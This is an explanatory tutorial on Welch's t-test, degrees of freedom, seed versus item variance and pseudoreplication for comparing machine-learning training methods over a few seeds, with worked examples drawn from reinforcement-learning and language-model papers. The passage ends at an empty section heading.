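# Welch's t-test and small-sample confidence intervals for comparing AI models across a few training seeds

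## Why training the same model twice gives two scores, and what a t-test asks

Welch's t-test is a statistical procedure for judging whether two groups of measurements come from sources with different averages. It compares the gap between the two group averages with the scatter inside each group, and it allows the two groups to scatter by different amounts. Machine-learning researchers use it to compare training methods. They train a model several times with each method, score every trained model on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), and then judge whether the higher average reflects a better method or luck. A run is one complete training that ends in one score. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, and an arm is all the runs of one method. Arms are usually small, often three or five runs, because each extra score requires another complete training.

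Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, show that two sets of runs of the same program can differ significantly. The program was the standard OpenAI implementation of DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error from a reward signal. It learned to control Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, in five runs labelled Algo1 and five labelled Algo2, and only the seeds differed. Each run's score was its average reward over the last 100 test episodes. Algo1 scored higher, and the error bands around the two learning curves did not overlap much. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031, below the customary limit of 0.05, and a second method, the bootstrap, gave a 95% interval for the difference of 259 to 1,564 points of reward, which excludes zero. Most readers of a results table would have taken Algo1 for the better algorithm.

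A year earlier, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) had made a similar comparison in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, using ten runs of another algorithm, TRPO, all with identical settings. When they split the runs into two sets of five, the averaged learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. That p-value is hard to compare with the 0.031 because the test covered the whole course of training instead of one final score per run. Both cases still show that, with only a few runs, identical algorithms can look different. This risk was common, since every deep reinforcement learning paper in the Henderson review used five seeds or fewer, according to Colas and colleagues.

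### Where the randomness comes from

A neural network starts training from random weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, and sees its training examples in shuffled order, a small batch at a time. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, counts both among the random factors of an experiment. A fair comparison averages over many shuffles, because no particular one is of interest. Reinforcement learning adds more randomness because the model produces its own training data by sampling actions, in an environment that may have random elements too. Hardware adds a little even when the seed stays the same. Graphics chips add up long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that can change between runs, and because each addition rounds, the totals can differ in their last digits. Thousands of training steps can then amplify the difference.

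Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained language models to reason in Greek, and accuracy barely changed whatever they tried. They blamed the training data for several weeks and built five more versions of it. Then they trained one configuration three times and changed only the seed, which set the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data. The test questions stayed the same, and the models always chose the most likely next word, so the evaluation added no randomness. The three scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every difference between data sets and recipes that they had been trying to explain.

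How much scores vary between seeds depends heavily on what is measured, so a rule of thumb from one benchmark is of little use on another. Image classification is the usual example of low variation. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) recounts that the accuracy of one standard network on the ImageNet benchmark had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points across 50 seeds. The same paper found a standard deviation of 28.8 points across just ten seeds for certified robustness (a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input will not alter the model's answer).

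The final score of a training method is a random variable. It has a mean, which is the average score over endless repeated training runs, and a spread around that mean. A claim that method B beats method A is about their means, which we can't observe directly because we only have scores from a few runs of each method.

### The vocabulary, on ten invented scores

Suppose two methods, A and B, each get five runs on a benchmark with a maximum of 100 points.

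| Method | Scores of the five runs | Sample mean | Per-run standard deviation (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 72, 71, 74, 73 | 72 | 1.6 |
| B | 73, 75, 71, 76, 75 | 74 | 2.0 |

The sample mean is the average of the observed scores, and it estimates the true mean. The per-run standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a single run from the mean of its own arm. Its true value is written σ, and the estimate from the sample is written s. It has to be calculated from the scores of independent runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, distinguishes this from the variation in score between checkpoints of one run, which is easy to compute but doesn't measure how much scores differ between runs.

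A standard error is the standard deviation of an average, or of a difference between two averages. If someone repeated all five runs of method A, the new mean would not be exactly 72, but it would vary less than single runs do, because high and low scores partly cancel. The standard error is about 0.7 for A's mean, 0.9 for B's mean, and 1.1 for B's 2-point lead, which combines the uncertainty in both means.

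The null hypothesis is that the two true means are equal. The p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least as large as the one observed, measured in standard errors and in either direction, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. Welch's test gives p = 0.12 for these ten scores. If A and B had the same true mean and their scores followed a bell curve, about 12 experiments in 100 would show a gap at least this large relative to its standard error. Researchers commonly set a threshold of 0.05 in advance and call a result statistically significant if its p-value is lower, so B's lead is not statistically significant by that standard.

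A test with such a threshold can make two kinds of mistake: finding a difference that doesn't exist, or missing one that does. The false positive rate is how often the test finds a difference when the true means are equal. With a threshold of 0.05 it should be 5%, and the DDPG experiment was one of these false positives. Power is how often the test detects a true difference of a given size. If the invented scores were exactly representative, with a true difference of 2 points and a true standard deviation of 1.8 in both arms, five runs per arm would give a p-value below 0.05 in only about a third of experiments, and the rest would miss the improvement.

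Power depends on the size of the true difference relative to the noise. Statisticians measure this with the relative effect size, the true difference in means divided by the per-run standard deviation. In the example it is 2 divided by 1.8, or about 1.1. Williams repeats the psychologist Jacob Cohen's labels for effect sizes, in which 0.8 counts as "large". B's advantage is larger than that, but a test with five runs per arm would still usually miss it.

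### What a p-value and a 95% interval do not mean

People most often misread p = 0.12 as a 12% chance that the two methods are equal. The calculation assumes that they are equal, so its result cannot be the probability that they are. In the DDPG experiment, the p-value was 0.031 even though the two algorithms were known to be equal. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) add in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the p-value depends on every assumption in the calculation, including that nobody picked the analysis because its p-value was small. A researcher who tries eight variants and reports the best one violates that assumption, even if the arithmetic is correct.

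A large p-value is not evidence that two models are equal. At p = 0.12, the difference most compatible with the ten scores is still 2 points in favour of B. A small p-value does not show that an improvement matters, because with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes significant. Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists six principles from the American Statistical Association, which include several of these warnings. One principle is that scientific and business decisions should not rest only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

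A confidence interval is much more informative than "not significant". Greenland and colleagues describe a 95% interval as containing all the true differences that a test at the 0.05 threshold would not reject. For the invented scores, the interval runs from about −0.7 to 4.7 points. B might be slightly worse than A or more than 4 points better, and five runs per arm are too few to tell which.

A 95% confidence level means that, over a long series of valid experiments, 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. It does not mean that the true difference has a 95% chance of lying between −0.7 and 4.7, because any single interval either contains it or does not. In the example with the interval from 259 to 1,564, the true difference was zero, so the interval missed it. A confidence interval also does not give a range for the score of the next run, which varies far more than a mean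 does.

Experts make these errors too. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, statisticians and methodology teachers, and found misreadings in every group. Showing people intervals instead of p-values removed some mistakes, but error rates stayed high. Colas and colleagues make a similar error in a tutorial meant to make comparisons more careful, writing at one point that a significant result leaves less than a 5% chance of a zero difference.

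Their second method, the bootstrap, draws a new group of five from each arm's five observed scores, with replacement, so some scores may appear more than once and others not at all. It records the difference in means, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of those differences as the interval. This avoids assuming a bell curve, but it depends entirely on the observed runs being representative of all the runs that could have happened, and five rarely are. Colas and colleagues checked both methods with 42 runs of a single algorithm, repeatedly drawing two random groups and testing them against each other. With five runs per group, the bootstrap found a nonexistent difference about 10% of the time, and Welch's test did so somewhat more than the intended 5% of the time.

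### Student in 1908, Welch in 1947

The t-test for small samples goes back to William Sealy Gosset, a chemist at the Guinness brewery in Dublin. Zabell (2008), in *On Student's 1908 Article "The Probable Error of a Mean"*, describes how Gosset kept running into the limits of the statistics of the day because his materials varied and his series of experiments were short. Guinness did not let its chemists publish under their own names, so he signed as "Student".

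The standard practice was to compute s from the sample, treat it as the true sigma, and look up the probabilities in a table of the normal curve. Student objected in *The Probable Error of a Mean* that with few observations s is itself so uncertain that judgments based on it "may become altogether misleading". For example, Kirouane and Petrocheilos computed a standard deviation of 4.4 points from their three runs of the Greek fine-tune, and the 95% interval for the true value ran from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

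A sample whose scores lie close together by chance gives an s that is too small, which makes a modest gap look large in units of s. Student worked out how often this happens for every small sample size, assuming normally distributed observations. His curve, now called the t distribution, has heavier tails than the normal curve. For ten observations, the normal curve gave odds of about 7,000 to 1 that the true mean was no more than 1.3 standard deviations above the sample mean, while Student's gave about 550 to 1. He tested his results by writing the heights and finger lengths of 3,000 criminals on pieces of cardboard, shuffling them, and dealing out 750 samples of four.

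His result for two observations, that the true mean has an even chance of lying between them, is easy to verify. Each observation is equally likely to fall above or below the true mean, so half of all pairs have one on each side. If you run a training method twice, the interval between the two scores will therefore miss the true mean half the time.

For the ten invented scores, the normal curve would give an interval of about −0.2 to 4.2 points, and the t distribution widens it modestly to −0.7 to 4.7. How much wider it gets depends on the degrees of freedom, the amount of information behind the estimate of the spread. With three runs per arm, the interval widens much more. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), which compares ways of pretraining language models with three seeds each, has to extend its intervals 4.30 standard errors on either side of each mean, compared with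 1.96 under the normal curve.

Student's examples each concerned a single mean. Ronald Fisher, who supplied the rigorous proof, showed in 1922 that the same distribution also covers the difference between two means. This two-sample version, still called Student's t-test, pools the scatter of both groups into one estimate and so assumes that the two true spreads are equal. Welch (1938), in *The significance of the difference between two means*, warned that the test can mislead when the spreads differ, and found that estimating each spread separately is less prone to bias. Welch (1947), in *The Generalization of Student's Problem When Several Different Population Variances Are Involved*, gave an exact solution for unequal, unknown spreads and a simpler approximation that again uses Student's t. The approximation agreed very closely with the exact answer for large samples and substantially for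 small ones.

There is rarely a reason to expect two training methods to be equally noisy, and a few runs don't reliably show which is noisier. When Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG, five runs of each gave standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. With ten runs of each, they were 1,086 and 1,454, so the order had reversed.

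## Deciding what counts as one observation

A t-test can be run on any two columns of numbers, so the analyst has to decide what each row represents. In a comparison of training methods, each row is one training run. Three runs scored on 1,000 questions each produce 3,000 graded answers, but the sample size is still n = 3.

The 1,000 answers of one run come from the same trained model, so their errors tend to be correlated. In the Greek fine-tuning experiment of Kirouane and Petrocheilos, the lowest-scoring run left out the requested answer line on 41% of the questions, while the other two runs left it out on 10% and 3%. A different seed had changed the model's behaviour on hundreds of questions at once, and testing more questions would only have measured the same failure more precisely.

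Counting answers instead of runs makes the interval far too narrow. With 1,000 questions, the choice of questions alone gives each score a margin of ±3.4 points. Treating the 3,000 answers from the three runs as independent would shrink that margin to about ±2.0 around the average of 73.8. Applying Student's t distribution to the three run scores gives ±10.9.

Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends reducing each independent run to one number before any test. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) deliberately makes the mistake to show its effect. It compares two training settings on 90 pairs of scores, but some of those scores are two readings of the same trained model, and treating all 90 pairs as independent overstates the sample size about tenfold. The average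 difference is statistically significant with the inflated count but not with the correct one.

Evaluating the same trained model again doesn't add a training run either. *WinDOM* (2026), a paper on teaching small models to find items on a computer screen, evaluated one trained model three times and got 278 out of 510 correct every time, because the model always chose its most likely output. Entered as three runs, those scores would have a standard deviation of zero. When a model samples its answers at random, repeated evaluations differ, but the spread comes only from the sampling. It makes sense to average those scores into one score for that run.

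### Trained models, training methods and benchmarks

Williams distinguishes comparing predictors, which are finished models, from comparing the learning algorithms that produce them. A claim about algorithms can concern either one fixed benchmark or the wider pool of questions that the benchmark represents.

| Question | What varies by chance | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Do these two trained models differ on questions of this kind? | The questions, and any randomness in the answers | One trained model per method and many questions |
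| Do the two training methods differ on this benchmark? | The seeds | Several runs per method |
| Do the two training methods differ on questions of this kind? | The seeds and the questions | Several runs per method and many questions, with both sources of variation in the analysis |

Developers usually release one trained version of a frontier model, so outsiders can only compare the finished models. That is often enough for someone choosing which one to use. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. The analyst subtracts one model's score from the other's on every question, then divides the standard deviation of those differences by the square root of the number of questions to get the standard error. Subtracting removes much of the noise from questions that are hard for both models. In Miller's invented example,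 a 2.5-point lead on 5,000 mathematics problems has an interval from 1.2 to 3.8. A 3.1-point deficit on 164 programming problems has an interval from −7.2 to 1.0, which includes zero, so it doesn't show which model is better.

Questions can be pseudoreplicated too. The reading benchmark DROP asks several questions about each passage, and when Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Sampling several answers per question reduces the randomness of the answers but not the variation between questions. If question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that the randomness of the answers was usually the larger source of variance when comparing two language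 models, so the extra answers are often worth having. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to more than two models.

None of this can show why one released model beats another. The better model may have a better architecture or better data, or it may have had a lucky seed. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) retrained the language model BERT from scratch 25 times. On most tasks, the original BERT's score fell within the range of the new ones. But it beat all 25 on one task, QQP, and did worse than them on the reading test SQuAD. Randomness and small differences in the training set-up may both have contributed. A researcher with only the original checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) could not have known that its QQP score was unusual.

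### Seed variance and item variance

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, whose main subject is how to show that two methods perform equally well, split the variance of a run's score into two parts:

σ² = σ²(seed) + σ²(item)

Seed variance is how much the trained model's true quality changes from run to run. Item variance is the error from measuring that quality on a limited number of test items. For accuracy, item variance is p(1 − p)/m, where p is the proportion correct and m is the number of questions. The variance of the difference between two arms is then σ₁²/n + σ₂²/n, where σ₁² and σ₂² are the two arms' variances.

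Suppose each run gets its own sample of 1,000 questions, accuracy is about 75%, and the seed standard deviation is 2 points. The item standard deviation is 1.4 points, so the total standard deviation of a run's score, σ, is 2.4. With three runs per arm, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points. Using 10,000 questions per run would reduce it only to 1.7, because the seed variance doesn't change. Using twelve runs per arm with 1,000 questions each would reduce it to 1.0.

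Welch's test doesn't require estimating the two parts separately, because the variance s² between the observed run scores already contains both. This is also true when all runs share one test set, as they nearly always do, except that s² then describes the variation on that set.

Adding a separate term for item variance to s² is a mistake, sometimes a large one. Knopov and Shvai took 25 of the MultiBERTs runs on SST-2, a task of judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. On 82% of the 872 sentences, all 25 runs were right. Because the runs agreed so often, the formula for item variance gave 3.6 times the variance observed between runs. Adding that term to s² would have raised the planned number of runs per method from 5 to 20.

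The opposite mistake, common in published error bars, is to resample the test items and ignore the seeds. Knopov and Shvai simulated two equally good methods on a shared test set, with a seed standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. They computed 95% intervals by bootstrapping the items while keeping the trained models fixed. Those intervals contained the true difference of zero only about 53% of the time, whether each method had 2 runs or 12, because more runs brought the estimate closer to zero but also narrowed the interval. Such an interval is valid for comparing the particular models that were trained, but not for comparing the methods used to train them.

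Resampling both runs and items did better, but with two runs per method its intervals contained the true value only 84% of the time. Coverage reached about 94 to 95% with five to eight runs. For two or three runs, Knopov and Shvai recommend Welch's interval on the run scores.

Welch's interval on a shared test set doesn't account for how the methods would compare on other questions. One method may happen to suit the questions in this set, and that advantage doesn't shrink with more runs or show up in s². Resampling the questions can account for it if they are a random draw from a well-defined pool. Finding out whether the benchmark itself is peculiar requires testing on other benchmarks.

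### How much of the noise comes from training

The Greek experiment suggests counting each seed as one observation. The standard deviation between its three runs was 4.4 points, compared with about 1.7 points from question sampling (a margin of ±3.4), though three runs give only a very rough estimate of the variation between seeds.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026) used far more runs in *Memory or a Clock?*, training two small agents, one with memory and one without, to find a red ball in a simulated grid world, with 30 seeds for each. Every trained agent then played the same 64 test maps three more times with fresh random choices of action. The noise from these random choices made up 16% of the variance between seeds for the agent with memory and 37% for the one without. Most of the variation therefore came from real differences between trained agents, so extra evaluations saved few runs. Detecting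 a 5-point gap would take about 43 seeds per agent with one evaluation per seed and 36 with three.

The results were very different for a yes/no measure of whether a run had "acquired" the task, meaning that its success rate passed a threshold at two checks in a row. Evaluation noise made up 76% of the measure's variance, and replaying the saved checkpoints changed the answer for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. A score near a threshold can fall on either side of it by luck, so the success percentage is a much better observation than the yes/no result.

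Narrowing the interval around the gap to ±5 points took 21 seeds for a claim about only the 64 test maps and 178 for a claim about maps in general. Adding maps would be a more efficient way to support the broader claim than adding seeds.

The training seed isn't always the largest source of variation. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points across repeated evaluations of the same models on 30 competition mathematics problems, compared with 0.3 points across three training runs. With so few problems, a short pilot that repeats both training and evaluation is a better guide than any general rule.

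### Runs that are not independent

Several fine-tunings of one pretrained model share the random variation from its pretraining. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each of their 25 pretrained models five times, which gives 125 scores per task. Knopov and Shvai found that scores from the same pretrained model had a correlation of 0.38 on two of the three tasks they analysed. On those two tasks, by the usual formula for grouped data, the 125 scores carry about as much information as 50 independent ones.

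Training runs can share a starting point if the claim concerns only the later stage of training. The three training seeds in *WinDOM* all began from the same checkpoint, and accuracy varied by at most 0.9 points on each benchmark. That range describes only the final stage of training and would probably be wider if the earlier stages had been repeated. Under Knopov and Shvai's rule, a run must include every random stage that the compared methods repeat. Sharing a seed between runs of two methods is a separate issue and may call for a paired test.

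Checkpoints from one training run are not separate runs either. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on ARC Challenge had a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of training. Benchmarks that were noisy between checkpoints also tended to be noisy between seeds, so one run can help identify a noisy benchmark. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), on tools for finding interpretable features inside neural networks, has 108 scores per metric, from nine snapshots of each of only 12 runs. Its analysis separates variation between methods, seeds and snapshots. For two of the standard metrics, the choice of method accounted for only about a tenth of the variation.

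This problem affects the best-known p-value in the field, the p = 0.0016 that Henderson and colleagues reported for their split TRPO runs. They reported it with t = −9.09, and their caption describes an "average 2-sample t-test across entire training distribution". A single test comparing five final scores with five others can't produce both numbers. With 8 degrees of freedom, as in Student's test, a t of −9.09 gives p ≈ 0.00002. With 4, the fewest that Welch's test could use here, it gives 0.0008. The reported numbers look like averages of many t-values and p-values along the two training curves.

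Neighbouring points on those curves come from the same ten models, so averaging over them adds no runs, and t = −9.09 does not show how often identical runs look this different. When Henderson and colleagues compare different algorithms, they use the final returns of five runs per algorithm, which correctly treats each run as one observation.

### Runs and checkpoints chosen for their scores

Leaving out bad seeds biases the mean upwards and the standard deviation downwards. Henderson and colleagues list the number of trials in seven earlier works, two of which reported only their best runs, such as the top two or top five. If scores follow a bell curve, the best three of ten runs average about 1.1 standard deviations above the method's true mean. That is as large as method B's advantage in the invented example with ten scores. Researchers should fix the number of runs, and the rule for excluding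 any that crash, before anyone sees the scores.

Choosing the best checkpoint on the test set has a similar effect. *Position* (2026), a paper on reproducibility, lists it among common bad practices, along with deciding when to stop training by looking at test results. In one set of Henderson and colleagues' TRPO runs on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the average return was 2,021 and the maximum was 3,229. The comparison is unfair even if both methods are treated this way, because the noisier method gains more from taking a maximum. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate validation set avoids the problem, and so does always using the last checkpoint.

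Uneven tuning can create a gap between methods even when every run is independent and none are dropped. Henderson and colleagues trained PPO on Half-Cheetah with two network sizes and got average returns of 2,201 and −1,180. A new method would easily beat the second version, and a t-test would correctly show that the gap was not due to chance. Both methods need comparable tuning, on seeds that aren't used in the final comparison.

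A baseline can look fair and still lack information the other agent has. In the grid-world comparison, the agent with memory led by 25 points over 30 seeds, and more runs would only have confirmed the lead. But each episode had a time limit, and only the agent with memory could keep track of the time. When Reveron-Fonseca gave a memoryless network of the same size the current time step as an extra input, it came within 3.3 points of the agent with memory on new maps.

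## Computing Welch's test and its confidence interval

Once every run has a single score, Welch's test needs only three numbers from each arm: the number of runs n, the sample mean x̄ and the per-run standard deviation s. The square of s is the sample variance:

s² = Σ(x − x̄)² / (n − 1)

The sum runs over the n scores x of one arm. The formula divides by n − 1 because scores lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so dividing by n would underestimate the variance on average.

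Because the runs are independent, the difference between the two sample means has variance σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂. Putting the estimates in place of the true variances and taking the square root gives the standard error (SE):

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The t statistic is the observed difference, measured in standard errors:

t = (x̄₂ − x̄₁) / SE

To turn t into a p-value, the test needs to know how heavy the tails of the t distribution should be. The Welch–Satterthwaite formula supplies the degrees of freedom, written ν:

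ν = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [ (s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1) ]

The two-sided p-value is the probability that a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom gives a value at least as far from zero as t, in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in true means is

(x̄₂ − x̄₁) ± c × SE

where c is the critical value, the distance from zero that the same t distribution exceeds only 5% of the time.

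For the ten invented scores of methods A and B, the variances are 2.5 and 4.0. Dividing each by 5 gives 0.5 and 0.8, which add up to 1.3, so the standard error is 1.14. The difference in means is 2, so t is 2/1.14, or 1.75. The degrees of freedom are 1.3² / (0.5²/4 + 0.8²/4) = 7.6. The critical value is then 2.33, and the interval is 2 ± 2.65.

### Where the degrees of freedom come from

The formula for ν follows from asking how reliable the estimated standard error is. Wang and Jia (2022) give a short derivation in *Te Test*. It starts from the chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of the squares of k independent draws from a standard normal. This distribution has mean k and variance 2k.

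If the scores in an arm are normally distributed, (n − 1)s²/σ² has a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. So s² equals σ² on average and has variance 2σ⁴/(n − 1). With three runs, the standard deviation of s² is as large as σ², which makes s² an unreliable estimate of σ² in such a small arm.

Now let V be the estimated squared standard error, s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂, and let V₀ be its true value, σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂. The mean of V is V₀. Its variance is the sum of the variances of its two parts:

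Var(V) = 2(σ₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + 2(σ₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1)

V is a sum of two chi-square variables with different scales, and such a sum usually has no chi-square distribution of its own. The statistician F. E. Satterthwaite proposed treating it as if it did, by replacing V with V₀ times a chi-square variable divided by its degrees of freedom ν. That replacement has mean V₀ whatever ν is, and variance 2V₀²/ν. Setting 2V₀²/ν equal to Var(V) and solving for ν gives

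ν = V₀² / [ (σ₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (σ₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1) ]

The true variances are unknown, so the test substitutes s₁² and s₂², giving the formula above. It uses the t distribution, which is defined as the distribution of a standard normal variable divided by the square root of an independent chi-square variable that has first been divided by its degrees of freedom. When the true means are equal, Welch's t has this form, except that its denominator only approximately follows the required distribution.

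Nagananda and Kim (2025), in *A unified approach to the Behrens–Fisher problem*, derive a compact exact formula for the distribution of t, but it requires the two true variances, which the researcher doesn't know. Welch's method avoids needing them by estimating a single number, ν, from the data. Lloyd, in *2-Sample t-Distribution Approximation*, shows that this approximation is exact when both arms have the same number of runs and the same true variance. Otherwise it matches the mean and variance of V but generally not its exact shape, and it is least accurate for arms of two or three runs.

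### The lowest and highest possible values

The degrees of freedom always lie between the smaller of n₁ − 1 and n₂ − 1 and the total n₁ + n₂ − 2. To see why, let r be the share of the squared standard error that comes from arm 1, so that arm 2 contributes 1 − r. Dividing the formula through by V² gives

1/ν = r²/(n₁ − 1) + (1 − r)²/(n₂ − 1)

If m is the smaller of the two denominators, replacing both with m cannot make the right-hand side smaller. Since r² + (1 − r)² is never more than 1, 1/ν is at most 1/m, and ν is at least m. For the upper limit, the right-hand side is a quadratic in r with a minimum of 1/(n₁ + n₂ − 2) at r = (n₁ − 1)/(n₁ + n₂ − 2), so ν is at most n₁ + n₂ − 2.

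The upper limit is the number of degrees of freedom in Student's test. When both arms have the same number of runs, Welch's test reaches it only if the two sample variances are identical. With three runs per arm, ν is between 2 and 4. If one arm's standard deviation is twice the other's, ν drops from 4 to 2.9, and the critical value rises from 2.78 to about 3.2.

von Davier (2025), in *An Improved Satterthwaite Effective Degrees of Freedom Correction for Weighted Syntheses*, notes that Satterthwaite's formula tends to give too few degrees of freedom when each variance is estimated from very little data. Suppose two arms of three runs each have the same true variance. The correct value is 4, but the formula gives 4 only when the two sample variances are identical, which almost never happens, and gives less than 4 otherwise.

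With equal n, Student's test and Welch's test produce the same t. The pooled variance in Student's test is then the average of the two sample variances, (s₁² + s₂²)/2. Multiplying it by 2/n gives the squared standard error, (s₁² + s₂²)/n, the same as in Welch's formula. Only the degrees of freedom differ, 2n − 2 for Student's test and ν for Welch's. In an example from the documentation of SciPy, a scientific library for Python, the two tests compare two samples of 500, and their p-values differ only in the eighth decimal place. With three runs, the difference in p-values can be large.

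Because ν depends on the data, a t further from zero does not guarantee a smaller p-value. In one of the three-seed comparisons in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, t was −6.78 and p was 0.0017. In another, t was −7.88 but p was higher, at 0.0022. These values imply about 3.6 degrees of freedom for the first comparison and about 3 for the second.

Lloyd also describes a shortcut for hand calculation, which sets the degrees of freedom to their lower limit, the smaller of n₁ − 1 and n₂ − 1. It gives wider intervals than Welch's formula. In Lloyd's example, which compares the lung capacity of two groups of 30 children, the shortcut gives 29 degrees of freedom, Welch's formula 48.2 and Student's test 58. The critical values are all between 2.00 and 2.05, so the choice hardly matters there. With three runs per arm, the critical value is always 4.30 for the shortcut and 2.78 for Student's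 test.

### Critical values, and the cost of using 1.96

Tables such as Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student’s t-Distribution* list the critical values. The column headings usually give the probability in the upper tail only, so a two-sided test at the 5% level uses the 0.025 column.

| Degrees of freedom | Two-sided 5% critical value | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.71 | One mean from 2 runs |
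| 2 | 4.30 | One mean from 3 runs, or two arms of 2 with equal s |
| 3 | 3.18 | One mean from 4 runs |
| 4 | 2.78 | One mean from 5 runs, or two arms of 3 with equal s |
| 8 | 2.31 | Two arms of 5 with equal s |
| 18 | 2.10 | Two arms of 10 with equal s |
| No limit (normal curve) | 1.96 | Very many runs |

Welch's formula rarely gives a whole number of degrees of freedom. Software uses the fractional value directly. With a table of critical values, you can round down, which makes the interval slightly too wide.

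With few runs, "mean ± 1.96 standard errors" is too narrow to be a 95% interval for the mean of a single arm, though many people use it whatever the sample size. If the scores are normally distributed, it contains the true mean about 70% of the time with two runs, 81% with three, 88% with five and 92% with ten. For the three Greek fine-tuning runs, using 1.96 would give a margin of ±5.0 points instead of ±10.9.

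Using 1.96 in place of c also makes differences look significant when they aren't. When both arms have the same sample standard deviation s, the observed difference in means must exceed c × √(2/n) × s to be significant. The table below gives this threshold in units of s, and the threshold from using 1.96. The last column is the false positive rate of a test that uses 1.96 when both arms have the same true mean and variance.

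| Runs per arm | Difference needed | Difference needed if c were 1.96 | False positive rate with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.30 s | 1.96 s | 19% |
| 3 | 2.27 s | 1.60 s | 12% |
| 5 | 1.46 s | 1.24 s | 9% |
| 10 | 0.94 s | 0.88 s | 7% |

On ImageNet, where the standard deviation between seeds was 0.1 points, two arms of three runs each would need an observed gap of about 0.23 points to pass the test. If both arms were as noisy as the Greek fine-tuning runs, the observed gap would have to be about 10 points. A true difference equal to the threshold would pass only about half the time, because the observed difference falls below the true one about as often as above it.

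Requiring that the two arms' error bars not overlap is much stricter than the test. With three runs, the 95% interval for a single mean extends 2.48 s on either side. Two such intervals stop overlapping only when the means are about 5 s apart, more than twice the difference needed for significance in the test. Overlapping bars therefore do not show that a difference is insignificant, and readers need the interval for the difference itself.

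### A full example with five and ten runs

Colas and colleagues compared two DDPG variants on Half-Cheetah. One explores by adding random noise to the agent's actions, and the other by adding it to the weights of the agent's neural network. Over five runs each, the action-noise variant had a mean return of 3,523 with a standard deviation of 1,341, and the weight-noise variant had a mean of 4,905 with a standard deviation of 990.

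The difference in means is 1,382. The squared standard error is 1,341²/5 + 990²/5 = 359,656 + 196,020 = 555,676, so the standard error is 745 and t = 1,382/745 = 1.85.

For the degrees of freedom, the numerator is 555,676², about 3.09 × 10¹¹, and the denominator is 359,656²/4 + 196,020²/4, about 4.19 × 10¹⁰. Dividing gives 7.4, a little below the 8 degrees of freedom in Student's test. The two-sided p-value is 0.10. The critical value is 2.34, so the margin is 2.34 × 745 = 1,745 points and the interval runs from about −360 to 3,130 points. After ten training runs, weight noise might still be anywhere from slightly worse than action noise to nearly twice as good.

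Colas and colleagues then took ten runs of each variant. The table puts the two calculations side by side.

| | Five runs per arm | Ten runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Means | 3,523 and 4,905 | 3,690 and 5,323 |
| Standard deviations | 1,341 and 990 | 1,086 and 1,454 |
| Difference | 1,382 | 1,633 |
| Standard error | 745 | 574 |
| t | 1.85 | 2.85 |
| Degrees of freedom | 7.4 | 16.7 |
| Critical value | 2.34 | 2.11 |
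| 95% interval | −360 to 3,130 | 420 to 2,850 |
| Two-sided p, recalculated | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| p as published | 0.1 | 0.0037 |

The recomputed five-run p-value matches the published one, but the ten-run p-value does not. Rounding in the published means and standard deviations is far too small to explain the gap. A two-sided p of 0.0037 would need a t of about 3.4, not 2.85. A one-sided test would halve the recomputed p of 0.011 to about 0.0056, which doesn't match either. Without the twenty individual scores, a reader can't tell whether the error is in the published p-value or in one of the summary numbers.

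Both p-values are below 0.05, so the conclusion at that threshold does not change. But Colas and colleagues advise a stricter threshold because the test's assumptions may fail, and only the published value is below 0.01. Anyone who publishes a p-value should also publish the run scores, which fit on one line for ten runs.

### Why the interval and the p-value always agree

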